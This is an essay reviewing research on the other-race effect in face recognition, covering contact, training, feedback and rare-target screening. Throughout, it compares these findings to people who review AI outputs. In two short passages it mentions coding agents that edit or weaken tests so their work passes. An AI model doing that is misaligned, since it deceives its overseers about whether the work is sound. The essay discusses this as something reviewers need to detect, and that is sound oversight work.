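Instructions to try harder can only work if people weren't trying hard enough before. Kate Crookes and Gillian Rhodes tested whether people make less effort with other-race faces. In the version of their study presented in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts* (2016), participants studied faces for either three seconds or as long as they liked. When they had the choice, they did not spend less time on other-race faces, and nobody reported making more effort with own-race faces. In the experiment by Tüttenberg and Wiese, participants rated the special effort they made at 5.0 out of 7 for East Asian faces and 3.7 for white ones, and those who received the instructions did not differ significantly from those who didn't.

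Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the worst cases either. *Specifying the role of expertise in person perception*, from CCD, an Australian research center on cognition and its disorders, reports that about 8% of people recognized other-race faces poorly enough to count as clinically impaired. They did not report making less effort with other-race faces than with own-race ones, but they were more likely to have little contact with the other race and to be at the low end of the normal range with own-race faces.

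The matching and sorting experiments by Wang and colleagues partly tested the same question. Their 70 Asian and 70 white participants could take as long as they wanted, and neither group consistently spent longer on own-race faces. The researchers also reasoned that if people see own-race faces as individuals but other-race faces only as members of a category, skill with own-race faces should only weakly predict skill with other-race faces. But the two were correlated in the matching task, with coefficients from 0.42 to 0.62. The pairs that Asian participants found difficult also tended to be difficult for white participants, which would be expected if both groups used similar perceptual processes.

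This is good evidence against two entirely separate ways of seeing faces, but weaker evidence against a role for motivation. If stopping at a face's racial category reduced everyone's accuracy by about the same amount, the people who were best with own-race faces would still be best with other-race faces. Wang and colleagues also point out that people who avoid another group get less practice with its faces, so social preferences could make them worse at perceiving those faces over the years.

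All of these participants knew they were in a face experiment, which gave them a reason to look carefully. People passing strangers in the street have no such reason, and the social-cognitive account may describe them better. A reviewer is more like the participants, because examining each item is the job. In the eye-tracking study, however, participants who had 16 seconds to look at eight faces favored those of their own race. A reviewer with a crowded queue might also spend more time on the items that are easiest to understand.

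### High-status jobs and attention to race

Motivation sometimes appears to help. In *The impact of social motivation on the other-race effect*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed Chinese students faces with either high-status job titles underneath, such as doctor or CEO, or low-status ones, such as courier or cleaner. For other-race faces, d′ was 0.12 with low-status titles, barely better than guessing, and 0.65 with high-status titles. The title's status made almost no difference for own-race faces, at 0.34 and 0.36.

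Fan and colleagues conclude that high status made the other-race effect disappear. But the gap between own-race and other-race faces was not statistically significant with low-status titles either (p = 0.14), so there was no clear effect for high status to remove. The analysis included only 45 students, who each studied about eight faces per condition. The improvement for high-status faces of another race is interesting, but an experiment that first established a clear other-race effect would better test whether status can eliminate it.

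We also can't be sure what people attend to from their instructions or job titles. Guilbert, Kinoshita and Curby (2023), in *Individuation, Categorization, and the Other-Race Effect in Face Recognition*, controlled attention more tightly by giving participants a task to do while they studied the faces. In the individuation task, participants saw one face at a time and indicated whether it showed the same person as the previous face. In the categorization task, they indicated whether it showed someone of the same race.

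In the first experiment, 50 white students did the individuation task. Their accuracy was 96.6% for white faces and 94.7% for Black faces, so they must have been attending to identity. Yet their later memory was no better than after simply watching the faces, and the other-race effect was just as large. In another experiment, with fewer faces to remember, the reported averages imply a gap in d′ of roughly 0.13 after the individuation task, compared with 0.36 in the control group. The difference was not significant (p = 0.10), but a modest benefit is still possible when there are fewer faces to remember.

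Attending to race had a clearer result in that experiment. It eliminated the other-race effect (the gap was −0.04), mainly because participants remembered white faces less well. When there were more faces to learn, the categorization task lowered memory for both races and the gap remained. Attention to the category can therefore make a skilled observer perform like an unskilled one. Attending to identity for a few minutes did not give anyone in these experiments the missing skill.

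### An other-race effect with invented races

With real faces, social history and visual experience are hard to separate, because people who see fewer faces of another race often also regard its members as outsiders. In *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect* (May 2026), Sanchez, Martin and Soto avoided this problem by generating several "alien" races whose faces varied in structure roughly as the faces of human populations do. No participant had met these races before or had any social history with them.

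The researchers randomly assigned participants to three kinds of training. One group learned to identify 25 faces from one race by name. A second group learned to decide whether faces belonged to another race, without learning who anyone was. The third group did both tasks, each with a different race. Everyone then took a recognition test on all the races. Participants who did both tasks became better at recognizing faces from the race whose members they had named, and worse at recognizing faces from the race they had only categorized. The other two groups' results were consistent with this.

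The experiment shows that a learning history can produce the asymmetry without real racial groups, but not that real other-race effects arise only in this way. The conference abstract doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect. The results support part of each account. Practice at telling individuals apart improved recognition, as the perceptual account predicts, while practice at categorizing seems to have done some harm, which fits Hugenberg and colleagues' emphasis on categories.

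If the harm from categorizing extends beyond faces, it could affect reviewers whose main job is sorting. Someone who spends months labeling AI outputs as billing questions or refund requests sees many of them but gets little practice telling sound refund decisions from faulty ones. Such a reviewer might feel more and more familiar with the material without getting better at finding its faults. No experiment described here tested this with AI outputs.

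### Asking a reviewer to be careful

The evidence favors the perceptual account for people who are already trying, which probably includes most reviewers of unfamiliar material. Telling someone who has never studied the brain to be careful with a phrase like "basilar ganglia" may make them reread more and perhaps flag more phrases, but it should do little to help them tell wrong terms from right ones.

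A warning is more likely to help a reviewer who knows the subject but has stopped looking closely. The university labels made people worse at remembering faces they were able to tell apart, and a neurologist skimming the fiftieth report of the day may be in a similar position. An employer can find out which problem a reviewer has by using seeded errors to measure d′ before and after a warning. If d′ rises, inattention was at least part of the problem.

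The reviewer's instructions probably matter too. Participants in the 2007 experiment and its repetitions were asked to attend to whatever made each face different, but were not told which features to look at. For the man in the face-space example, "look harder at these women" would be a similarly general instruction, while "look at their chins" would give him a dimension he had been missing. Someone reviewing a coding agent's work could likewise be told to check whether the agent had edited any tests. Such a specific instruction covers only faults that somebody has thought of in advance, and it works only if the reviewer can recognize an edited test.

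## Does exposure alone help?

If the other-race effect comes mainly from a lack of practice, as the perceptual account holds, people who meet more members of another race should be better at recognizing their faces. Psychologists call this everyday exposure "contact." The social-cognitive account also predicts that contact helps, because someone who regularly deals with members of a group has more reason to see them as individuals. By analogy, one might hope that a reviewer who knows little about radiology would learn to spot faulty reports just by reading many of them.

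### How much contact explains

Most researchers measure contact by asking participants about it. In one widely used questionnaire, participants rate how much they agree with 15 statements about their dealings with people of their own race and of another. Other researchers use a person's circumstances, such as how many years a Korean has lived in France. Such facts are easier to verify, but they don't show whether the person has any French friends.

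The researchers then correlate contact with the size of each person's other-race effect. A correlation of −1 would mean that contact predicts the effect perfectly, with more contact going with a smaller effect, and 0 would mean that it predicts nothing. Meissner and Brigham put the average at −0.13 in 2001, based on 29 studies. Singh, Mellinger and colleagues (2021), in *Does Cross-Race Contact Improve Cross-Race Face Perception?*, pooled 207 tests from 65 papers and got −0.148. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for:

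(−0.13)² = 0.017, or 1.7%

(−0.148)² = 0.022, or 2.2%

So contact accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the effect between people. This doesn't mean that contact removes 2% of the effect. Suppose the own-race advantage in d′ averages 0.47, as in the earlier memory example, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone whose contact is one standard deviation above average has more contact than about 84% of people. Their expected advantage is 0.148 × 0.5 = 0.07 smaller, or 0.40, so they would still have most of the usual difficulty.

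Even this may be an overestimate. The average correlation was −0.17 in published work but only −0.06 in unpublished work, which suggests that studies finding no effect often go unpublished. When Singh and colleagues used a statistical method to fill in 26 apparently missing results, the average shrank to −0.05, which would explain 0.25% of the variation. A later thesis, Mac Donnell (2023), *A Meta-analytic Review of the Contact, Outgroup Ethnic-Nationality Effect (OENE) and Prejudice*, reports a correlation of −0.11 between the amount of contact and the effect. It draws on much of the same literature, so it is not independent confirmation.

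In nine of the tests that Singh and colleagues pooled, researchers gave people practice with other-race faces in the laboratory. The average correlation in these tests was much stronger, at −0.38. Singh and colleagues count this practice as contact, but it is closer to training than to everyday exposure.

### Following people by GPS

People may not remember how many members of another group they deal with, and inaccurate answers would weaken any correlation. Stelter, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Real-life outgroup exposure, self-reported outgroup contact and the other-race effect*, therefore also estimated exposure from participants' locations. They ran six studies with 2,660 participants in the United States and Germany. In three, they used internet addresses to find each participant's city and looked up its racial makeup. In two larger studies, with 1,079 people each, they used postal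 codes, census blocks or city districts.

In the last study, 109 people in Hamburg let a phone app record their location for two weeks. Someone who split their time equally between a district where 10% of residents had a Turkish migration history and one where nobody did would get an exposure score of 5%.

None of the location measures was related to the other-race effect. In the two large studies, 4 of 30 correlations with contact measures were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. The four ranged from −0.08 to 0.06, so each explained less than 1% of the variation. They also formed no clear pattern, since the American ones involved contact in adulthood and the German ones contact in childhood.

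The GPS result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an app can record that someone spent the afternoon in a diverse district but not whether they spoke to anyone there. The study's face test was also too unreliable for any measure of contact to predict its scores well. People's scores on one half of the test did not predict their scores on the other half (the correlation was −0.29). The two large studies are more convincing, because Stelter and colleagues chose sample sizes that gave them a 95% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.10.

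### Contact in childhood

McKone, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *A critical period for faces*, proposed that earlier studies had disagreed because they ignored how old people were when the contact took place. To test this, they needed people whose surroundings had changed as they grew up, and Australian universities had many. The 373 participants formed four samples: Asians who had grown up in Asia and moved to Australia at 17 or later, Asians who had grown up in Western countries, white people who had grown up in Western countries, and Australians of British descent. The researchers tested this last group on faces of more southern European appearance.

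Participants learned six faces from each group and then had to pick them out from other faces in new photographs. Each person's other-race effect was their score for own-group faces minus their score for other-group faces. Participants also reported how much contact they had with each group at primary school, at secondary school and as adults, for example among classmates, friends and neighbors.

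If contact matters, people who had more contact with the other group should show a smaller other-race effect, and people who had more contact with their own group should show a larger one. All 20 correlations for contact at ages 5 to 12 ran in the predicted direction, and 13 were individually significant. These correlations were not independent, because a child with many Asian classmates often has many Asian neighbors too. To allow for this, the researchers randomly reassigned the face scores among participants a million times, and calculated that the probability of getting such a strong pattern by chance was below one in a million. The participants with the most childhood contact showed no other-race effect on average. This fits studies of Koreans adopted by French families between the ages of 3 and 9, who show either no effect or a reversed one.

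Contact in adulthood showed no such pattern. The Asians who had moved to Australia as adults had lived there for one month to five years, and those who had stayed longer were no better at recognizing white faces relative to Asian ones. People with many other-race friends did no better than people with few.

The table sets these results beside the average correlations that Singh and colleagues found for contact at similar ages.

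| Age at contact | Correlations in the predicted direction (McKone and colleagues) | Individually significant | Probability of the whole pattern by chance | Average correlation (Singh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 20 of 20 | 13 | below 0.000001 | −0.25 |
| Secondary school | 13 of 16 | 0 | 0.063 | −0.26 |
| Adulthood | 19 of 29 | 1 | 0.119 | −0.13 |

The two sources disagree about teenagers. McKone and colleagues think easy learning largely ends at about 12, though they accept that teenage contact may have a small effect. Singh and colleagues found no drop between primary and secondary school, but a significantly weaker relationship after 18. The average relationship they found for adults is small but reliably different from zero, at least before any correction for missing studies. An adult may gain a little from contact, but neither source gives much reason to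 expect more.

McKone and colleagues compare this with learning a language. An English-speaking child who moves to France picks up French through ordinary life and sounds like a native speaker. An adult usually needs lessons and often still has an accent decades later. The resemblance begins in infancy. Babies can at first distinguish unfamiliar kinds of both speech sounds and faces, but they lose this ability without exposure.

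Unlike face recognition, some skills do not develop through exposure alone. People see hands all their lives without becoming good at telling others apart by them. Reading has to be taught explicitly at any age, and learning it changes the brain in similar ways in children and adults. Judging radiology reports and computer programs seems more like reading than like recognizing faces, so a reviewer need not have started in childhood to learn it. But adults who learn to read have a teacher, and a reviewer does not get one just by working through a review queue every day.

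A weakness of the study is that participants had to recall their primary-school classes years later. A student who finds Asian faces easy to recognize might assume she knew many Asian children. McKone and colleagues reply that such guessing would have affected reports for every age, whereas only the oldest memories were clearly related to the face scores. Reports of later contact also predicted lower prejudice, so they were not just noise.

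These are good answers, but they don't rule out other differences between childhoods. Parents who choose mixed schools may differ from other parents in ways that matter. The childhood results also come from only three of the four samples, because the Asians who grew up in Asia had almost no white classmates. Only 57 white participants could be included.

### Skill that carries over

In *Perceptual tuning through contact*, Correll, Ma and Davis considered whether contact might help only some people. They gave 583 white participants a contact questionnaire and a memory test with Black and white faces. The participants had already taken two tests with white faces, one of memory and one of matching photographs that stayed in view.

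Contact alone made no difference to the other-race effect, but it seemed to matter in combination with matching skill. Among people with little contact with Black people, those who were better at matching white faces were also better at remembering white faces, but not Black ones. Among people with a lot of contact, those who were better at matching white faces were better at remembering both. One explanation is that skill with faces carries over to another group only after someone has seen enough of its members to learn how their faces differ from one another.

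This result needs to be replicated, because it appeared only after the researchers had statistically removed the skill that the two tests shared. A combined score for general face ability showed no such pattern. Many participants also scored near the maximum on the matching test, where the average was 37 out of 40. The 45 "super-recognizers" in the sample, who had exceptional ability on both tests, remembered all faces better than other participants did. But their own-race advantage was just as large, and contact did not detectably reduce it.

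### Years of service at the passport office

Passport officers get far more practice than most people at comparing strangers' faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested officers in Sydney who had done the job for an average of 8 years and 7 months. Thirty of them sat at their desks while students came up one at a time and presented a card. The card brought up a photograph on the officer's laptop, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether it showed the student.

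The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. If rejecting a fraudulent photograph counts as a hit, these rates give a d′ of about 2.6. The officers' real work is probably harder, because the genuine photographs in the test were only a few days old and each impostor came from a small, varied group of students.

Officers with more years of service were no more accurate. White and colleagues found the same in two further tests with pairs of photographs. In one, 27 officers did about as well overall as 38 university students but took much longer to decide. In the other, officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% in the general population. Some officers got everything right and others scored below 70%, but years in the job did not explain the difference.

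*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), a later study by the same research group, tested passport staff on a task much closer to reviewing AI output. Face-recognition software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's, and a person then had to decide whether any of the eight was the applicant. The 24 passport staff did about 60 such checks a day in their normal work, so they were used to the software as well as to faces. They were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for untrained students and members of the public. Years of service again made no detectable difference.

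Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They had more training, worked alongside other specialists and may have stayed in the role because they were good at it, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

With samples this small, a modest benefit of experience could have gone undetected. The officers were also much older than the students on average, which could have hidden some benefit of practice. Even so, if practice alone were effective, eight years of daily work should have produced a visible advantage.

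### Practice without correction

White and colleagues suggest that officers learn little because they rarely find out whether they were right. When an officer accepts a fraudulent photograph, the applicant leaves with a passport, just as after a correct decision, so the officer gets no signal to look at faces differently next time.

The man in the earlier face space example ignores chins, which would help him tell Cleo from Dina. Meeting Dina another hundred times won't necessarily make him notice her chin if he thinks half of those meetings were with Cleo. He needs some sign that he has made a mistake, such as Dina telling him her name.

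A reviewer of AI output can be in the same position. In the earlier worked example, the newcomer approves 792 of 1,000 outputs, including 8 faulty ones. If nobody reports those 8, they feel like successes, and the newcomer may become more confident without getting any better. Learning is even slower when faults are rare. The 2015 study cites an estimate that about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, someone who checks 60 a day handles a fraudulent one about every seven working days, so even prompt feedback on every mistake would give them few chances to learn from missed fraud.

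But lack of correction can't be the whole explanation. Friends correct anyone who calls them by the wrong name, yet having other-race friends did not help the adults in McKone's study. In childhood, seeing people around the neighborhood seemed to help as much as having friends. Adults may learn to recognize their friends, perhaps by hair and voice, without learning to tell strangers of that race apart.

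### The best case for contact

Defenders of contact can argue that the correlations are small because the measurements are poor. A noisy measure hides part of any real relationship, and a standard correction estimates how much:

true correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(reliability of contact measure × reliability of effect measure)

Contact questionnaires can reach a reliability of about 0.9, but the study of 129 people that Meissner and Brigham cite found a reliability of only 0.21 for the own-race advantage. Correcting for this unreliability changes the observed correlation from −0.148 to −0.34, and contact would then explain about 12% of the stable differences between people instead of 2%. But if the true observed correlation is −0.05, the estimate after correcting for missing studies, contact would explain only about 1%. McKone and colleagues used a more reliable face test and still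 found no benefit of contact in adulthood, so measurement noise is unlikely to be the only reason the correlation is weak.

A better argument is that lifelong contact can reduce the other-race effect, though a few recent years of contact cannot. *Boundaries of the Other-Race Effect in Monoracial and Biracial Individuals*, a conference poster by Brieke, Wilbourn and colleagues (2025), reports that lifetime contact reduced the effect in monoracial young American adults. Infants may need much less contact. *Community diversity and the other-race effect in infancy* describes studies in which short sessions with other-race faces weakened the effect in infants.

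The results of Correll and colleagues suggest that contact may also prepare people to benefit from something else. A reviewer who has read thousands of radiology reports at least knows how much sound ones vary, and might gain more from a specialist's corrections than someone who has read ten. McKone and colleagues cite work finding that adults can improve somewhat with other-race faces when they get feedback over thousands of trials. Exposure may also help more with some materials than with faces, since people who use AI a lot can be unusually good at recognizing AI-written text.

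## Training and feedback: what improves discrimination, and how far it carries over

People see many faces in everyday life but seldom learn when they have confused two of them. Training can provide that feedback, along with a task that depends on telling individuals apart. Psychologists have tried it with faces, birds and X-rays of baggage. The most useful experiments test people on items that were not in the training, because reviewers judge AI outputs that nobody has checked before.

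### Learning faces by name

In individuation training, people learn to identify individual faces rather than sort them into groups. Tanaka and Pierce, in *The neural plasticity of other-race face recognition*, compared the two tasks in 23 students at a Canadian university. Most were white, and none had daily contact with African American or Hispanic people. Each student learned to identify individuals from one of these groups and only sorted faces from the other by race.

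The training took five 45-minute sessions on consecutive days, and each session introduced eight new faces from each group. Each student learned to tell apart the faces in one group by pressing a different key for each, such as A or S, and pressed O for every face in the other group. After each response, students saw whether they were right, and the program corrected any mistake. They had to get every face right before moving on, and by the end of the session they had to answer within two seconds. Over the week, they learned 40 individuals from one group and saw faces from the other group equally often.

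The students took an old/new recognition test before and after the training, on faces that were not in the lessons. All the faces had the same hair and clothing, so the students could only use facial features to tell them apart. Average d′ rose from 0.51 to 0.93 for the race they had individuated, and from 0.49 to 0.79 for the race they had only sorted. The gain of 0.42 after individuation is almost as large as the 0.47 that the woman in the earlier memory example lost with other-race faces. But the gain after sorting was more than two-thirds as large, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically reliable on d′. The difference was closer to reliable on accuracy, which rose from 59% to 67% after individuation and from 59% to 63% after sorting (p = 0.058).

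Some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice, since the researchers used the same photographs both times. An untrained group would have shown how much. The test also included no own-race faces, so the results can't show whether the training narrowed the gap between own-race and other-race recognition.

The brain recordings gave a clearer result. Tanaka and Pierce measured the N250, a brain signal that appears about a quarter of a second after a person sees a picture and tends to be stronger for things the person has learned to tell apart. It grew for new faces of the individuated race, but not reliably for those of the other race. Individuation had evidently changed how the students processed these faces, though its extra benefit to recognition was small and uncertain.

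Lebrecht, Pierce and colleagues (2009), in *Perceptual Other-Race Training Reduces Implicit Racial Bias*, gave the two kinds of training to separate groups of ten white participants. One group learned to tell African American faces apart (individuation), and the other sorted the same faces by race. Both groups improved. Afterward, the individuation group recognized African American faces better than the other group, but the difference in how much the two groups improved again fell just short of significance (p = 0.079). The comparison after training also seems to treat the results of 20 people as 40 independent scores, which would make the difference look more reliable than it is. In the individuation group, the people whose recognition improved most also showed the largest drop in automatic negative associations with African American faces. Lebrecht and colleagues conclude that one change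 caused the other, but results from ten people are weak evidence for that.

Sorting faces by race is much easier than identifying them, so participants may simply have paid more attention to the faces they had to identify. A later experiment addressed this by making both tasks hard. White participants learned to identify individuals of one race, either African American or Hispanic. They practiced equally on faces of the other race, but made difficult judgments about eye brightness instead. They became better at telling new faces apart specifically for the race they had learned to identify. Exposure, attention and the satisfaction of succeeding at a hard task can't easily explain that, so the benefit probably came from practice at telling people apart. By analogy, carefully checking the formatting of a thousand radiology reports may not make someone any better at finding wrong diagnoses.

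### Owls and herons

Experiments with birds show larger effects, perhaps because most people start with so little practice at telling species apart. Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005), in *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, trained students on ten species of owl and ten species of wading bird, such as herons and egrets. Half the students learned to identify the owls by species but classified the wading birds only as wading birds. The other half did the reverse. All the students saw both families equally often.

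The researchers tested the students by flashing two different photographs for 150 milliseconds each and asking whether both were of the same species. For the photographs used in training, d′, a measure of how well the students told species apart, rose from 1.87 to 4.13 after species training and from 1.66 to 2.21 after family training. For someone with no bias toward answering "same" or "different", those final scores correspond to about 98% and 87% correct. Exposure and repeated testing together therefore helped a little, but learning the species helped far more.

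The students then saw new photographs of the same species. Those who had learned the species did better than those who had learned only the family, so they had not just memorized particular pictures. The researchers also tested eight new species from each family. Species training helped students tell apart unfamiliar wading birds, such as whooping cranes and snowy egrets, but made little difference with unfamiliar owls. Perhaps the features that separate one heron from another also separate other wading birds, whereas each new owl differs from its relatives in its own way. If so, how far training carries over depends on how consistently the members of a category differ, which a trainer may not know in advance.

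These results describe only people who could learn the material. After the first day, Tanaka and colleagues dropped 7 of the 28 students for failing to learn the first six species. If an employer trained reviewers this way, a similar share might fail early in the training.

### Many pictures of the same person

People also have to learn which differences to ignore. A new haircut or a change of lighting can make two photographs of one person look like two people, which may be why participants in the sorting experiments made too many piles. Kho, Keeble and colleagues tested whether seeing a person in varied conditions helps (*Own- and other-race face learning in high and low variability*, 2025).

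In one of their experiments, 96 white and 95 Chinese Malaysian participants studied ten photographs each of several white and Chinese celebrities they didn't know. For some celebrities, all ten photographs came from a single interview, so only the expression and the angle of the head changed. For others, the photographs came from different days, with different hairstyles, clothes and lighting. Participants then saw new photographs and decided whether each showed someone they had studied.

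White participants had a d′ of 1.07 for Chinese faces they had studied in varied photographs, compared with 0.47 for those they had studied in similar ones. Varied photographs helped them just as much with white faces, raising d′ from 1.00 to 1.70, so the gap didn't close. Their own-race advantage was 0.63 with varied photographs and 0.52 with similar ones.

The test photographs were also varied, which favored people who had studied varied ones. In another experiment, participants judged whether a name matched a face, and white participants showed no reliable benefit from studying varied photographs. They may have had trouble with the Chinese names as well as the faces. Of the 41 people excluded from that experiment for typing names wrongly while learning them, 33 were white.

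These experiments tested whether participants could recognize people they had already studied. For a reviewer, the nearest equivalent would be recognizing a known fault in a new setting. Someone who has seen coding agents weaken tests in several programs might spot the same trick in another program, but this gives little reason to expect them to spot a different one.

### Courses for professionals

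White and colleagues found passport officers no more accurate overall than students. Officers often take courses in comparing faces, and some employers treat attendance as proof of competence. Courts may also accept it as evidence of expertise. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 11 such courses and tested four. All 11 covered facial anatomy and taught trainees to compare one feature at a time, but only two mentioned how often people make mistakes.

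The researchers tested two one-hour online courses, and the students who took them improved no more on three face-matching tests than students who took a course on workplace health and safety. The third, a half-day course, was for 204 Australian government staff, who had compared faces at work for an average of seven years. They improved no more than a control group that had studied conflict resolution. The result was the same for staff who had never had such training, so earlier training doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

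Yet 93% of the staff believed that the half-day course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of the control group. The course may have harmed their calibration by raising their confidence without raising their accuracy. An employer who judged the course by asking staff whether it had helped would have wrongly concluded that it improved their accuracy.

The fourth course lasted three days and trained 32 police officers and civilian staff in Britain. It taught the slow, systematic method of facial examiners, the specialists who compare faces for criminal investigations. The trainees improved to 93% on a standard test with clear photographs, but showed no improvement on a test with typical police material, such as a mugshot paired with a frame from a security camera. They scored 72% on that test after the course, compared with 71% for the untrained students in the control group. The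 poor images may not have contained enough detail for the method to help, but comparing such images is part of the work the police had sent them to train for.

Facial examiners do outperform untrained people, so expertise in this task exists. Towler and colleagues suggest it may come from talent, motivation, or years of mentoring by senior colleagues, who correct examiners' decisions and discuss the features behind them. They also cite an experiment in which people who were poor at matching faces did better in later tests after working with a partner who was good at it.

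### Feedback on every decision

Telling people whether they were right can improve their accuracy faster than a course. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, asked 84 students to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. After each decision, half the students saw a message telling them whether they were correct, with both faces still on the screen. Their accuracy rose from 82% on the first eight pairs to 92% on the last eight. Students who got no feedback scored 85% on both sets. The test took about ten minutes.

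Both groups practiced the same amount, so this result supports the earlier explanation of why passport officers don't improve with years of service. But the feedback group started slightly lower, and each score covers only eight decisions per person, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The second experiment tested whether the improvement carried over to different faces. From 1,440 volunteers, the researchers chose 56 who were good at matching faces and 56 who were poor at it. Everyone judged 168 pairs, and a random subset of each group got feedback on their decisions. Everyone then took another test, without feedback, using photographs of British public figures whom few of the Australian participants knew. These photographs varied much more in lighting, expression and quality than those in the training.

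Feedback brought the poor matchers close to the level of the good ones on the new faces. Poor matchers who had received feedback had an average d′ of 1.45, compared with 1.16 for those who had not, which corresponds to about 77% and 72% correct with an unbiased criterion. The criterion didn't change significantly. Good matchers did not benefit on the new faces, with a d′ of 1.63 after feedback and 1.70 without it.

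White and colleagues think feedback taught people to attend to more informative features. They argue that extra motivation is a less likely explanation because it should also have improved scores with familiar faces, and it didn't. This argument is weak, since they also suggest that those scores were already as high as they could be. People who learn that they keep making mistakes may well try harder, and poor matchers are told of mistakes most often.

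Feedback doesn't always help. *Can Training Enhance Face Cognition Abilities in Middle-Aged Adults?* (Dolzycka, Herzmann and colleagues, 2014) describes an older experiment that compared no feedback, verbal feedback and electric shocks in a session of less than an hour. Participants became worse at recognizing faces from their own ethnic group. All 11 professional courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed gave trainees feedback on practice exercises, and the short ones still failed. The amount of feedback may matter, since the poor matchers in the second experiment got 168 corrections in a row.

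Someone also has to know the right answer, which is rare outside a test. One alternative is to show people examples labeled as matches or mismatches while they work. In one experiment, this improved accuracy, especially among people who had been worst at the task, and the benefit continued after the researchers removed the examples. A file of past outputs could serve the same purpose for a reviewer if an expert had correctly labeled each one as sound or faulty.

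### Knowing where to look

The man in the earlier face-space example could have improved quickly if someone had told him to look at chins. *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021) describes a famous experiment with chicks that shows how well such instruction can work. Two psychologists interviewed a man who had sorted 55 million day-old chicks by sex over 50 years, and learned that males and females can be told apart by whether a tiny bead is convex or concave. After one minute of instruction on this feature, novices' accuracy rose by nearly 40%, and they matched five professionals with at least 18 years of experience.

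No single facial feature settles whether two photographs show the same person, but some features are more informative than others. Towler's group had earlier asked facial examiners to rate how similar each feature was in pairs of photographs. The examiners' ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as scars and freckles, best predicted whether the photographs showed the same person. Novices relied more on the eyes and the shape of the face.

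The researchers turned this into a slide course of about six minutes. In an experiment with 121 people recruited online, those who learned to compare ears and facial marks improved from 81% to 86% on a standard matching test. A second group received similar slides recommending the mouth and the shape of the face, which the examiners' ratings had shown to be least informative. Their accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. In a separate experiment with 60 students, the useful slides again helped, while the misleading ones made no difference.

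Trainees got better at noticing that two similar faces belonged to different people, but no better at recognizing one person in two photographs. Using signal detection analysis, the researchers attributed the benefit to greater sensitivity rather than a greater readiness to answer "different", which could produce the same pattern. With blurry images, in which ears and freckles are hard to see, the overall improvement was no longer statistically significant.

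As with the professional courses, people couldn't tell whether the training had worked. In the online experiment, 86% of those who had learned the wrong features believed they had improved, compared with 91% of those who had learned the right ones. Bad advice about where to look can therefore do harm that goes unnoticed unless someone measures performance before and after the training.

These experiments did not test the other-race effect, and similar advice has not reliably reduced it. *The own-group bias in face processing* (Wittwer, 2020), a doctoral thesis whose participants included white people in France and both white and Black people in South Africa, found that focusing on critical facial features increased the own-group advantage. Training sessions spread over several weeks had no effect on it, but training that used pictures of manipulated quality and closely resembled the final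 task did reduce it. Features that help with one group of faces may not help with another, so the advice has to come from evidence about the faces, or the AI outputs, that people will actually judge.

### When targets are rare

In most of these tests, about half the items were targets, such as pairs of photographs showing different people. Targets are rarer in real screening, where most passports are genuine and almost no bags contain a bomb. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

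Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, and his colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007 his group reported further experiments, including searches of simulated baggage X-rays. The effect was mainly a shift in the criterion, meaning that people needed more evidence before reporting a target but had not lost the ability to see one.

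Several attempts to persuade participants to adopt a better criterion failed, but brief retraining worked. At intervals, participants did a short block in which targets were common and they got feedback after every answer. When targets became rare again and the feedback stopped, they remained more willing to report a target for a while. Ordinary feedback is less useful when targets are rare, because nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find.

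Airports use a related method called threat image projection. While a screener examines real bags, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to an X-ray. It then tells the screener if they missed the picture or, if they reported it, that it was fictional. White and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for passport officers. The equivalent for reviewers of AI output would be to seed the output with known errors.

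The earlier worked example shows how much this could change. Suppose a screener with the specialist's d′ of 2.1 checks 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain a real knife. If a miss and a needless search are equally bad, the best criterion again finds only about 4 of the 20, with 2 false alarms. Now suppose the software projects knives into 80 of the other bags, so that 10% of all the bags seem to contain one. The evidence ratio required for an alarm falls from 49 to

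β* = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

A screener who adapts to the new rate finds about 10 of the 20 real knives and raises 16 false alarms among the 900 bags with no real or fictional knife. The screener's d′ is still 2.1, so the extra catches come entirely from a looser criterion.

A screener who can barely tell a knife from an umbrella (a d′ of 1.1) benefits much less, and still misses 18 or 19 of the 20 real knives after adapting in the same way. Projected threats can make a skilled screener more alert, but an unskilled one first has to learn what threats look like. The feedback may help with that too, if the pictures are varied enough.

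Screeners' performance on projected threats is easy to measure because the software records where it put them, but performance on real threats is much harder to measure because nobody knows how many got through. Improvement on projected threats is therefore good evidence about real ones only if the two look alike. Screeners who see the same pictures repeatedly may learn to recognize the pictures instead of the threats. White and colleagues cite research suggesting that learning carries over better when items are varied and repeated only a few times.

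### Trained items, new items and other categories

People improve most on the items they practiced. The clearest case is the birds from the training photographs, for which d′ more than doubled in a week. *The durability and specificity of perceptual learning* (Memory Key, 2011) describes a small study in which nine people learned to identify faces and six learned to identify patterns of visual noise, over two one-hour sessions. Their learning lasted but was specific to the images they had practiced. A reviewer trained on a fixed set of examples could likewise score well on those examples for a long time and still miss faults in new outputs.

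Improvement on new items from the same category is smaller and less certain. The bird experiment is good evidence of it, at least for new photographs of familiar species. Feedback helped poor matchers with new faces, and advice about ears and marks helped with new pairs of clear photographs. Individuation training probably helps with new other-race faces, but its advantage over simple sorting was marginal in both experiments that compared them directly.

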